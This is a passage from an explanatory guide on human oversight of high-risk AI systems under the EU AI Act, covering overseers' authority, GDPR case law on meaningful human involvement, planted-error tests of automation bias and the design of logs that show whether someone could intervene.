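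Employers may already have training records because Article 4, the Act's general duty on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025. Its original version required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Even that version required no exam or certificate, although training had to suit the person and the system, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*.

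Under the European Union's official text, the softer duty that replaced it in July 2026 still requires an organisation's measures to support literacy to take account of people's knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people affected. The measures must cover staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI systems on the organisation's behalf. Recital 8 gives the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations.

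A one-hour introduction to AI for all staff might satisfy Article 4, but it would not show that the weekend recruiter has the training to oversee this tool.

### Authority on paper and in the software

A useful appointment letter gives the overseer authority by naming the tool, the hours and the actions she may take on her own decision, from setting the tool aside for one applicant to stopping it. If the letter only lets her "recommend suspension to the head of HR", she cannot suspend the tool herself.

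An overseer can have real power to override even when some decisions need a manager's consent. A bank may reasonably limit the size of loan that an officer can grant alone, so that she can't approve a €150,000 mortgage the system has refused. She can still oversee the system if she can hold the refusal until someone with a higher limit decides, and if that person answers before the refusal takes effect. Waiting for consent to stop the system uses up the intervention window, so it makes sense to let the overseer stop it alone and require a second person's agreement to restart it.

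In a public body, the power to change a decision may depend on statute or formal delegation. If a benefits agency appoints an overseer who has no legal power to grant a claim, an internal letter can't give her that power. She would need a colleague with the power to grant claims on the same shift.

The assigned person's software permissions must then match her mandate. The evidence is a dated export of the permissions on her account, together with an attempt to use each one. A screenshot from an administrator's account doesn't show what her account can do, and an old export may be wrong if the vendor has since reorganised its user roles.

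### Penalties for overriding, and time to think

An overseer with a clear mandate and a working override button may still hesitate to use them if doing so harms her. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, argues that the Act requires a person who can override while "the systems penalize exactly that person". This is an opinion article and gives no measurements, but an employer could easily create such a penalty, for example by ranking recruiters by how often they agree with the tool or paying a bonus for filling vacancies quickly. Fear of blame can also discourage overrides. If she overrides a rejection and the new employee fails, everyone knows whose decision it was, but nobody finds out about the good applicants she let the tool reject.

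The Act does not expressly forbid an employer to penalise an overseer for an override. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but pausing a system is not reporting a breach. The better view is that the "necessary" authority in Article 26(2) includes protection from reprisal, because an overseer who would lose her bonus for an override will probably not make one. However, a regulator would have to derive that protection from the word "necessary" alone. Article 38(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) expressly prohibits organisations from dismissing or penalising their data protection officers for performing their tasks, so an employer could argue that the legislators knew how to write such a protection and left it out of Article 26(2).

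Even if recruiters are protected from penalties for overriding the tool, a recruiter who restores only applicants from her old university should be held to account. The employer can do this fairly by reviewing a sample of both the rejections she accepted and those she overrode, and judging them on what she knew at the time. It should review both because checking only overrides would make agreeing with the tool the safer choice for her.

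Lack of time can also limit authority. Suppose the employer has its two recruiters review all 300 of the tool's daily rejections, with a target of 200 reviews an hour each. That leaves 18 seconds per review, or an hour and a half of working time in total. If a proper review takes three minutes, they need 15 hours, which is a full day for both. An employer that allows only an hour and a half has in effect decided that the recruiters will approve most rejections unread, even if their appointment letters authorise them to override the tool.

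The eighteen-second target isn't conclusive on its own. That may be enough time to confirm that an applicant for a driving job has no licence, and an overseer who watches the overall rejection rate doesn't need to open every file. The employer should be able to explain what the reviewer checks in the time allowed and show that somebody measured how long those checks take.

### How an inspector could test authority

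The formal documents come from the employer, so an inspector needs checks that do not depend on its description of itself.

| Check | What the inspector does | Sign that the authority is hollow |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Asks the overseer, without her manager, what she would do if rejections doubled this afternoon | She would first ask permission, or believes that the task belongs to someone else |
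| Permissions | Has her try each act in her mandate on a test copy, using her own account | A control is missing, greyed out or available only on weekdays |
| Past overrides | Follows each one to the final decision and then to her next appraisal | Managers usually reverse them, or criticise her for them |
| Workload | Compares the hourly target with the time spent on each case | She approves cases faster than anyone could read them |

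The EU's list of inspection powers does not expressly mention interviews with staff, so whether a recruiter must answer questions depends on national law and on the employer's duty to cooperate. She may also answer in a way that protects her employer or herself. It helps to ask her manager the same questions separately, because a disagreement over who may stop the tool is useful evidence even if both answer sincerely.

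Past overrides are harder to stage, but their number alone does not establish whether recruiters had the authority to override. Suppose that in March, according to the log, recruiters overrode 20 of the tool's rejections and a manager reinstated 15 of those rejections. In April, the recruiters overrode only three. They may have learned that the decision was not really theirs. Or the manager may have been right about the 15, and the vendor may have fixed the tool at the end of March, so that fewer rejections needed overriding. To tell which explanation is right, the inspector has to read some of the cases and check who gave which reasons.

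A log with no overrides could come from an accurate tool or from overseers who have given up, so an employer with such a log needs other evidence, such as a drill. An inspector should not treat a high number of overrides as a mark of quality.

### Support

Support covers what the overseer cannot provide herself. In the recruitment case, it includes a colleague who can assess foreign qualifications, an IT desk that can cut off the mail service, and someone to cover her holidays. It also includes enough people to read applications while the tool is paused, and a manager who will defend the pause when departments complain about unfilled jobs.

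A rota, a contact list and a staffing budget would document most of this support. They are weak evidence if the IT desk closes on Friday evening, or if the qualifications expert has a full-time job elsewhere and has never taken a call. The inspector can check by ringing the numbers listed. Management backing is less well documented, but the inspector can usually judge it from the emails sent after the system was last paused.

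### Human involvement in data protection law

Because there are no rulings on Article 26(2), Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggested to Andrews that organisations look to the GDPR for guidance. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies often argue that a person was involved, so regulators and courts have had to decide what kind of human involvement means a decision is not solely automated.

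In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. It must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* draws the same lesson from the best-known case on the subject.

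In that case, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided on 4 April 2023, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on the case records that nobody at Uber contacted the drivers or heard their side. Uber argued that a risk team in Kraków investigated by hand every case that the software flagged. The court found no proof that this was much more than a symbolic act. It had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after the initial block and then decided whether to make it permanent. The entry's closing paragraph states the opposite result, but the EU agency Eurofound confirms that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence. In October 2023, Uber had to pay €584,000 in penalties because it was still in breach of the court's order to give drivers information.

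Uber could say that a team existed, where it sat and what it was supposed to do, but it lacked specifics. An employer with an organisation chart and a procedure can say roughly the same. The employer would be in a much stronger position with a dozen real cases in which a named recruiter looked at specified evidence and rejected the tool's result.

The court ruled on two related cases the same day. WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on Ola, another ride-hailing company, lists a "fraud probability score" and the allocation of journeys among the matters in dispute. The court treated both as automated decisions. A score can therefore bring a company under Article 22 before anyone takes a final step such as closing an account.

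The Court of Justice took a similar approach in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. According to the referring court, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This remains true when a person makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score. The ruling suggests that an overseer's formal position may count for less than her actual influence on the result. But frequent agreement alone doesn't prove that she lacks influence, since the tool may often be right.

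More recent decisions have increased the legal risk of automated decision-making but do little to clarify who counts as a competent reviewer. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on the explanation people can demand of an automated credit assessment. The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €825 million over automated decisions. The training company VinciWorks reports that the authority considered drivers' loss of access to the platform serious enough to trigger Article 22 of the GDPR. The law firm Cripps advises businesses to ask whether "meaningful human intervention" is available.

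### Article 22 is under revision but still in force

As of December 2026, the EU has not amended Article 22. The Commission proposed changes to it in November 2025, in an omnibus on data law that is still a draft. The AI omnibus, adopted in July 2026, is a separate law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that under the proposal Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, and fears that human intervention would become a formality.

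The member states have resisted that part. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise text that would keep the prohibition but clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken it. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations must wait until the European Parliament agrees its own position.

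### Why these cases do not settle Article 26(2)

Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person within the decision-making chain, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires an overseer outside it. An employer can therefore satisfy one provision without satisfying the other.

With the tool that holds each rejection for four hours before sending it, a trained recruiter watches the rejection rate and can stop the queue at any time. That may be good oversight under the AI Act, but nobody considers most of the applicants individually, so their rejections are probably still based solely on automated processing. The employer would then need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, such as explicit consent, and in most cases would have to let applicants obtain human intervention and contest the decision. If a recruiter instead reads and decides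 every application with care, Article 22 may not apply, but the employer still has a problem under Article 26(2) of the AI Act if she can't stop the tool when it goes wrong.

The guidelines mention authority and competence, while Article 26(2) adds training and support, so an employer could pass the guidelines' older test with a gifted recruiter who has no deputy. The Uber case began with drivers' requests for information, and Uber lost partly because it did not substantiate its defence. A market surveillance authority, by contrast, must state its own grounds for ordering a correction.

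Even so, the cases are the best available guide to how a court would treat a claim that a person was in charge. Both texts use the words "authority" and "competence", and it would be odd if a review that counts as symbolic under one law proved real authority under the other. Since the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, many employers will have to assess the same recruiter's role under both laws.

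### Outsourced overseers and small employers

Article 26(2) requires overseers to be "natural persons" but does not require them to be the deployer's employees, and Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. An employer may therefore hire an agency to oversee the recruitment tool at weekends. The employer remains responsible for assigning people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and an agency's general assurance that its staff are qualified would not show that they meet these conditions.

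Authority is the most likely weakness. The contract must let the agency's worker pause the client's tool without calling the client first, and the client must give her an account that can do it. An agency paid a fixed fee per reviewed application loses money when its staff take time to think, and it may fear losing the contract if they halt the tool too often. Paying by the hour reduces that pressure. If the vendor supplies the overseers, overriding the tool also means declaring their own employer's product faulty, so the client should keep its own power to stop the tool.

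A high volume of reviews can lead outsourced reviewers to use AI to do them. McClune recounts a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A client could prohibit this in the contract and look for signs of it, such as identical reasons in hundreds of reviews.

Small deployers are not exempt from Article 26(2), although the omnibus lets small providers use simplified technical documentation and promises small companies help with AI literacy. In a firm with eight employees, authority may be easy to show, because the owner can switch off any tool the firm uses. She is more likely to lack knowledge of the tool and someone to replace her when she is ill. She could train one colleague, give him his own account and written permission to stop the tool without asking her, and set the tool to hold all rejections when neither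 of them is available. Two pages could document these arrangements, provided the colleague has tested that he can stop the tool.

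## Testing overseers with planted errors

A recruiter can have the training, the permissions and the time to override the tool and still approve a wrong rejection because it looks right to her. A stop drill doesn't test for this, since she learns from the alert that something has gone wrong. The employer can test what she notices without an alert by mixing wrong outputs in with correct ones and counting how many of the wrong ones she catches.

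Under Article 14(4)(b), overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. AESIA recommends planted errors for this purpose, in addition to training.

### The forced error mode

AESIA calls the technique "forced error". The provider builds in a mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs. The deployer switches it on in a test environment, with data and cases like those in live use, and analyses how people respond. It does this before launch and later as training.

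The overseer has to spot the wrong output, mark it as wrong and supply the right one. In the guide's insulin example, the system detects abnormal blood values and proposes an unsuitable dose, which the doctor must reject and correct. In its social aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official must enter the correct range. The correction needs checking as well as the rejection, because a doctor who rejects 40 units but enters 35 for a patient who needs 4 would still give a harmful dose.

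AESIA keeps the mode out of production because, in live use, a patient would inject any planted wrong dose that the doctor missed. Drills use a copy for the same reason.

The guide does not specify how many errors to plant. If the vendor has not built the mode, an employer can make its own version by changing the scores of invented applicants on a test copy before the recruiter sees them.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

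Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well people pick out a signal from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI, with inaccurate and unfair outputs as the signal. The theory provides three useful measures:

- The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides.
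- The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she overrides.
- Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well she tells wrong outputs from correct ones.

Sensitivity is the difference between the two rates after converting each to a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Suppose a recruiter reviews 1,000 rejections on the test copy, of which 40 are planted errors. She catches 26 of the 40 and wrongly overrides 48 of the 960 correct rejections. Her hit rate is 65%, her false alarm rate is 5%, and *d′* is 0.39 − (−1.64), or about 2.0.

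She has overridden 74 rejections, or 7.4%. A colleague could reach the same rate by overriding rejections at random, without reading any.

| Measure | Recruiter | Colleague who overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Planted errors caught | 26 of 40 | About 3 of 40 |
| Correct rejections overridden | 48 of 960 | About 71 of 960 |
| *d′* | 2.0 | 0 |

An employer that reports only an override rate of 7.4% has therefore proved very little.

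A hit rate reported alone can also mislead. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment with an automated mine-detection aid that had two settings. At one setting, the aid found 78% of the mines and raised false alarms on 12% of the trials without a mine. At the other, it found 90% and raised false alarms on 24%. Its sensitivity was about 2.0 at both settings, the same as the recruiter's. She could likewise raise her hit rate to 90% by overriding more often, without getting any better at judging applications.

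False alarms also do harm. Without oversight, the tool would have made 40 wrong decisions in the test. The recruiter left 14 of them uncorrected and added 48 of her own, for a total of 62. Her work was still worthwhile if wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant is at least twice as bad as interviewing an unqualified one, as most people would probably agree. But professionals sometimes discount good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Scoring overseers on the errors they catch, but not on their false alarms, would encourage them to discount good advice too.

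### What experiments have found

Researchers have been planting or tracking AI errors for several years, mostly in medicine. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians diagnose 200 knee scans twice, with and without AI, two weeks apart. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. In 132 of the 290 mistakes they still made with it (45.5%), the clinician had been right without the AI but gave a wrong answer after the AI gave one.

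*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* overstates the 45.5% by citing it as an instance of Article 14(4)(b) failing. The figure is a share of the mistakes clinicians made with the AI, and they made many more without it. The study's results also imply that clinicians went along with the AI in roughly a quarter of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right alone. That figure is more useful for an overseer test. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, so a form on which recruiters declare that they are aware of automation bias is weak evidence that they resist it.

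*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier mammography experiment that found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Few deployed products would be wrong 30% of the time, so these figures do not predict what happens in a clinic, but they show that even very experienced overseers need to be tested.

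*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) comes closer to the recruitment case. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers each received a pupil's exercise with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, and a list showed which answers were correct. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

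A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. When the mark was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.6 if they thought the AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, they were 22% further off with the AI label. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. A harsh mark resembles a tool's rejection of a qualified applicant, so an employer should plant wrong rejections as well as wrong invitations. Unlike a recruiter reading a CV, the teachers had the answer in front of them, so this experiment measured their reluctance to correct a machine more than their ability to find its errors.

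### Training, explanations and workload

Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial did not measure how much worse they would have done without it.

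In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, switched to wrong AI advice less often than the general public did (3.9% against 9.0%). However, the cadets were no more likely to accept correct advice, and they differ from the public in many ways besides training.

Warnings about AI errors help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), volunteers classified tissue samples for an invented disease with help from a biased AI. Those warned about AI errors followed its mistakes less often, and telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time worked better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. But people with both the AI and a warning still made more mistakes than people who worked alone. Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see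 how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. An employer can show them this with their results from a planted-error test.

A cue specific to each case seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, although the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

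AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which clinicians using a systematically biased AI were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. An employer therefore shouldn't accept an explanation screen as proof that recruiters will catch errors.

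Researchers disagree about the effect of time pressure, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, suggests that it may depend on the task. The effect of effort is clearer. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggestions for labelling data and corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people also put in less effort when the AI looked confident. The test copy must therefore have the same forms, confidence scores and hourly targets as the live tool, or the recruiter will be tested on an easier job than her real one.

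### When errors are rare

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on human monitoring, which shows that people become less likely to detect a signal as it becomes rarer and the watch becomes longer. An accurate tool makes errors harder for the recruiter to catch, because after 200 correct rejections she has little reason to expect that the next one is wrong.

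In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average. Taking the majority answer of seven students raised the miss rate, because the majority is usually wrong when most individuals are. Similarly, adding a second recruiter may not help much if both are used to a tool that is nearly always right.

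The students had no AI advice, so the percentages do not apply directly to overseeing AI. The pattern still matters for the recruiter's test, in which 4% of the rejections were wrong. If the live tool is wrong in 0.5% of cases, her hit rate in live use is probably below 65%. Testing her at the live rate would take 8,000 cases to include 40 errors, or 400 hours at three minutes each. It is more practical to test at 4% and treat the result as optimistic.

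Frequent errors are useful in training, though. In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the real set at 20% but varied it in the practice images, on which people received feedback. When half of the practice images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer in the real set. An employer could give recruiters regular practice on sets with many planted errors, and keep those results separate from the test results.

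### Building the test

The planted errors should be mistakes the tool could plausibly make. Rejecting a surgeon's application for lacking a driving licence would be too easy to spot. Mistaking a foreign diploma for a school certificate is more suitable, since that kind of error led to the employer's original problems. Past complaints, overrides and the vendor's list of known weaknesses are good sources of examples. Before the test, two experienced recruiters should agree on the right answer for each case without seeing the tool's score.

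Testers should also check the outputs they assumed were correct. If the tool was wrong in 10 of the 960 unaltered rejections and the recruiter overrode those 10, a tester who didn't check would count 10 correct overrides as false alarms. Testers can limit this check to the 48 unaltered rejections she overrode, which is much less work than checking all 960.

A test needs at least about 40 planted errors to give a usable result. If an overseer catches 26 of 40, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 50% to 78%. If the overseer catches 7 of 10, it runs from about 40% to 89%, a range that includes both poor and very good overseers. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many errors.

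As with the drills, the recruiter should know about the tests but not which cases contain planted errors. This is hard to do in a separate test environment, because anyone who logs in to a test copy knows to look for planted errors. The employer could make test sessions routine by including one in every shift, with the same screens as the live system and mostly ordinary cases. A thousand cases at three minutes each take 50 hours, so the test would have to run over several weeks anyway.

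Mixing invented applicants into the live queue would be more realistic. It goes against AESIA's advice, although the reason for that advice is weaker when the applicant isn't a real person. The employer would have to make sure that invented applicants can't take places on a real shortlist or distort the rejection rate that someone else is monitoring.

Reviewing accepted rejections is a safer way for the employer to check live work because it harms nobody, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends such audits. The employer can also find errors this way that no tester would have thought to plant. But reviews are inefficient when errors are rare. If 1% of rejections are wrong and the recruiter catches 65% of those, a sample of 200 accepted rejections will contain fewer than one missed error on average.

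### Fairness to applicants and staff

Planting an error in a real application would be hard to justify. At the recruiter's hit rate, 14 of 40 qualified people would lose their chance of a job so that the employer could measure her attention. Telling them afterwards would not restore that chance, so the employer should use invented applicants or old, properly anonymised applications.

The test can also harm future applicants by biasing the recruiter. In the experiments by Vicente and Matute, volunteers kept some of the AI's bias when they later classified samples without it. A recruiter who misses ten planted errors about Brazilian diplomas may come to believe that Brazilian diplomas don't count. She should find out soon after each session which cases were planted and what the right answers were.

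Her results are personal data, so the GDPR applies to them. The employer should tell her beforehand why it runs the test, who sees her score and how long it keeps the record. Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but it does not mention tests of overseers. National law may go further, as in Germany, where works councils have a say over technical devices that monitor employees' performance. An AI system that scored the recruiters could be high-risk under Annex III, but a simple spreadsheet would not be.

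A low score should lead to more training, a better interface or a different assignment. If it costs the recruiter her bonus, she will override anything doubtful during test weeks, which will raise her false alarm rate. The employer still needs individual results, because Article 26(2) concerns the competence of the people it assigns. Managers who don't assign overseers need only the team's results.

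### Choosing a pass mark

There appears to be no official pass mark. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without testable standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that people can justify any design in hindsight. This is another reason to set the pass mark before the test, as for a drill.

An employer can justify a pass mark by deciding how much harm it can tolerate. Suppose the tool rejects 300 applicants a day and 1% of the rejections are wrong, which makes 15 wrong rejections in a five-day week. The employer offers a second look to anyone who asks, and decides it can tolerate three missed errors a week. The recruiter must then catch 12 of the 15, or 80%. She fails if she catches 26 of 40 planted errors, and bad luck is an unlikely explanation because even the top of her confidence interval is 78%. She would have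 to catch 37 of the 40 to put the whole interval above 80%.

The employer can use the same calculation to set the limit on false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, she would wrongly override about 15 correct rejections a day while catching two wrong ones. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, describes oversight as effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Whether her oversight meets that description depends on how the employer weighs 15 unnecessary interviews against sparing two applicants a wrong rejection. The employer should record its judgement, because an inspector may weigh them differently.

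The employer can find out why she fell short by having her also read applications without the score. If she then catches 85% of the same kinds of error, she knows her job and the score is causing her to miss some. Hiding it until she has recorded her own view might help. If she catches 65% with or without the score, she needs training in foreign qualifications. The employer could also follow Goulas and colleagues and present some of the errors as a coworker's, to see whether she corrects people more readily than the tool.

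One overall mark can hide a dangerous weakness. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* raises this problem about average scores for people working with AI. The recruiter's 26 catches might consist of 25 of the 28 ordinary errors and only 1 of the 12 misread foreign certificates. She would then almost always miss the fault that led to 300 applicants being rejected. A separate mark for each serious kind of error would reveal this, provided there are enough planted cases of each kind. If no recruiter can pass the test on foreign certificates, the employer can have people assess those applications without the tool instead of relying on recruiters to catch its errors.

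## Logs and the evidence file

A drill shows what happened on one day. An employer that tests its recruitment tool every January must still account for the rest of the year, including whether anyone who could pause the tool was on duty each weekend. Logs, which a system records automatically as it runs, can provide much of the evidence for those other days.

Suppose the tool sends 300 rejections every day and holds each one for four hours before sending it. Over 26 weeks, it sends 54,600 rejections. The employer compares the logs with the staff rota and finds two Sundays when nobody who could pause the tool was on duty. Nobody could have intervened during the hold for those days' 600 rejections, which are 1.1% of the total. A drill on a Tuesday would not have revealed this. The logs don't show whether the recruiters who were on duty would have noticed a fault.

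### Who makes the logs and who keeps them

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime, and the provider is responsible for meeting this requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the system must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring under Article 26(5). An override could be relevant to all three, but the article does not mention overrides.

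Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. A casino's log must therefore identify both employees who confirmed a match. Article 12 does not expressly require a recruitment tool to record who accepted or overrode a rejection.

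Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. If the employer runs its drill every January and deletes logs after six months, then by the next drill it will have lost the records from the first half of the year. A better retention period would also cover the time that national law gives rejected applicants to bring a discrimination claim.

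Many recruitment tools run in the vendor's cloud, so the vendor may control the logs. Article 19, reproduced on activeMind.legal's *Article 19* page, requires providers to keep the logs they control for the same minimum period. The logs should exist, but neither article gives the employer a right to a copy. Article 13(3)(f) requires the instructions for use to describe any mechanisms that let deployers collect, store and interpret logs, but this helps the employer only if the product has such mechanisms.

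The Act does not define "control". If the employer can download the logs from the vendor's dashboard, an authority might well conclude that the employer controls them, so the employer is safer downloading them before the vendor deletes them. If the employer has no access, its contract should require regular exports and a final copy when the contract ends. Otherwise, the employer may learn in the seventh month that the vendor has deleted the only record of a disputed rejection.

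### Recording two actions

AESIA's two-action record goes further than Article 12. It pairs what the system proposed or did with what the responsible person finally did, whether that person approves decisions beforehand or reviews them afterwards. If the system rejects a candidate and a recruiter reverses this, the record contains "reject" and "invite", which shows that a person changed the decision.

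When both entries are "reject", the record is ambiguous. The recruiter may have read the CV and agreed, clicked without reading it, or wanted to restore the candidate but lacked permission. If the tool rejects applicants automatically, there may have been no human action. Software that copies the first entry into an empty second field would then record human agreement that never took place. The employer should check how its tool handles this case and ask the vendor to make it record "no human action" when nobody acted.

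### What a record needs to show that someone could intervene

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test for whether a record can support a legal finding. Under this test, a record *E* can support a yes-or-no finding *D* about specific events only if a single procedure *f*, applied to *E*, gives the correct answer in every case within scope.

Nobody can tell from a log whether a person was able to intervene if the log would look the same either way. Suppose the tool sends a rejection at 17:05 on two Saturdays. On the first, a recruiter with a working pause button is on duty, and on the second, nobody is. If the log records only the time and the fact that the tool sent a message, the two entries look the same.

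Janssen argues that a record needs two features to support such a finding:

- *Typing* connects the recorded event to the category that matters in law. The log must identify the message as the rejection of a job applicant.
- A *relation* connects the event to the other facts on which the finding depends. Here, those are who held override authority at that moment and how long they had to use it.

An inspector needs the typing to know whether message 20417 was a rejection or a newsletter, and the relation to know whether anyone could have stopped it. In this case, a recruiter had four hours to do so.

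The criterion is necessary but not sufficient. A record can have both features and still be incomplete, wrongly labelled or dishonest, and the person with authority may be incompetent. The criterion also covers only findings about particular events, so it cannot be used to judge whether a year of oversight was effective or fair.

Janssen argues that a bare log may satisfy Article 12 and still fail to show that the oversight required by Article 14 was possible. Janssen rates this reading as defensible but contestable, and does not claim that the Act requires any particular log format.

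An employer can use the criterion to find out what its logs lack before an authority asks. The criterion is arguably close to a truism, since a record that omits a fact can't prove it. Janssen accepts that it may be trivial if the records organisations already keep have both features.

Janssen has also planned an experiment. Three panels of practitioners, in fields such as data protection and audit, would examine the same cases, drawn from EU enforcement on automated decisions. The first panel would see only a bare log, the second would also see how the events are connected, and the third would see the log, the connections and the legal typing. Panelists could answer each question with yes, no or "cannot determine". If the first panel did as well as the third on relational questions, the criterion would be false or trivial.

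The July 2026 version reports no results, and Janssen had not yet recruited participants. The design cannot show whether the relations are still needed once the events have legal labels, because no panel receives the labels without the relations.

### The same rejection in two logs

Suppose the failure in the Saturday drill had affected a real applicant, a nurse whose application the tool rejected at 13:05. The monitoring alert came at 14:30 and the email went out at 17:05. The deputy on duty had written authority to pause the tool, but the pause button on his account was greyed out.

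| Field | Bare entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Message sent, permitted | Rejection of a job applicant sent |
| Application | 20417 | 20417 |
| Time | 17:05 | Rejected at 13:05, sent at 17:05, local time (UTC+2) |
| System's action | Not recorded | Reject, with a score of 31 against a cut-off of 50, in version 4.2 |
| Person's final action | Not recorded | None |
| Override authority | Not recorded | Deputy on duty, with a mandate to pause the tool but no permission on his account |
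| Time available | Not recorded | 155 minutes, from the alert at 14:30 |

The bare entry makes the rejection look routine. With the adequate entry, an inspector can see that the deputy had more than two and a half hours but no working control. The inspector would still have to check whether anyone else, such as an administrator, could have paused the tool in time.

The deputy's attempt to pause the tool may have left no trace, because software often records nothing when someone clicks a greyed-out button. Someone who saw only a log of button presses could conclude that nobody tried to stop the tool. The employer therefore also needs a record of account permissions, including past changes, because an export from today doesn't show what an account could do in March.

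These facts need not all be in one log. Janssen accepts any "functionally equivalent form", so the employer can combine the tool's log with the rota, the permission history and the monitoring alerts, but the clocks must agree. If the tool records times in UTC and the rota uses local summer time, the email that left at 17:05 local time appears in the log at 15:05. The deputy decided to stop the tool at 15:35 local time, so he would seem half an hour too late when he actually had 90 minutes left.

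### What tamper evidence proves

An inspector may suspect that someone edited the log after the complaint. One protection is a hash chain, in which the software calculates a short fingerprint *h* for each entry from that entry and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

*H* is a function for which it is practically impossible to find two inputs with the same result. If someone changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person with full control of the log could recalculate all these fingerprints, so the employer should regularly send the latest one to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. The recipient can then detect any later change to the entries that fingerprint covers.

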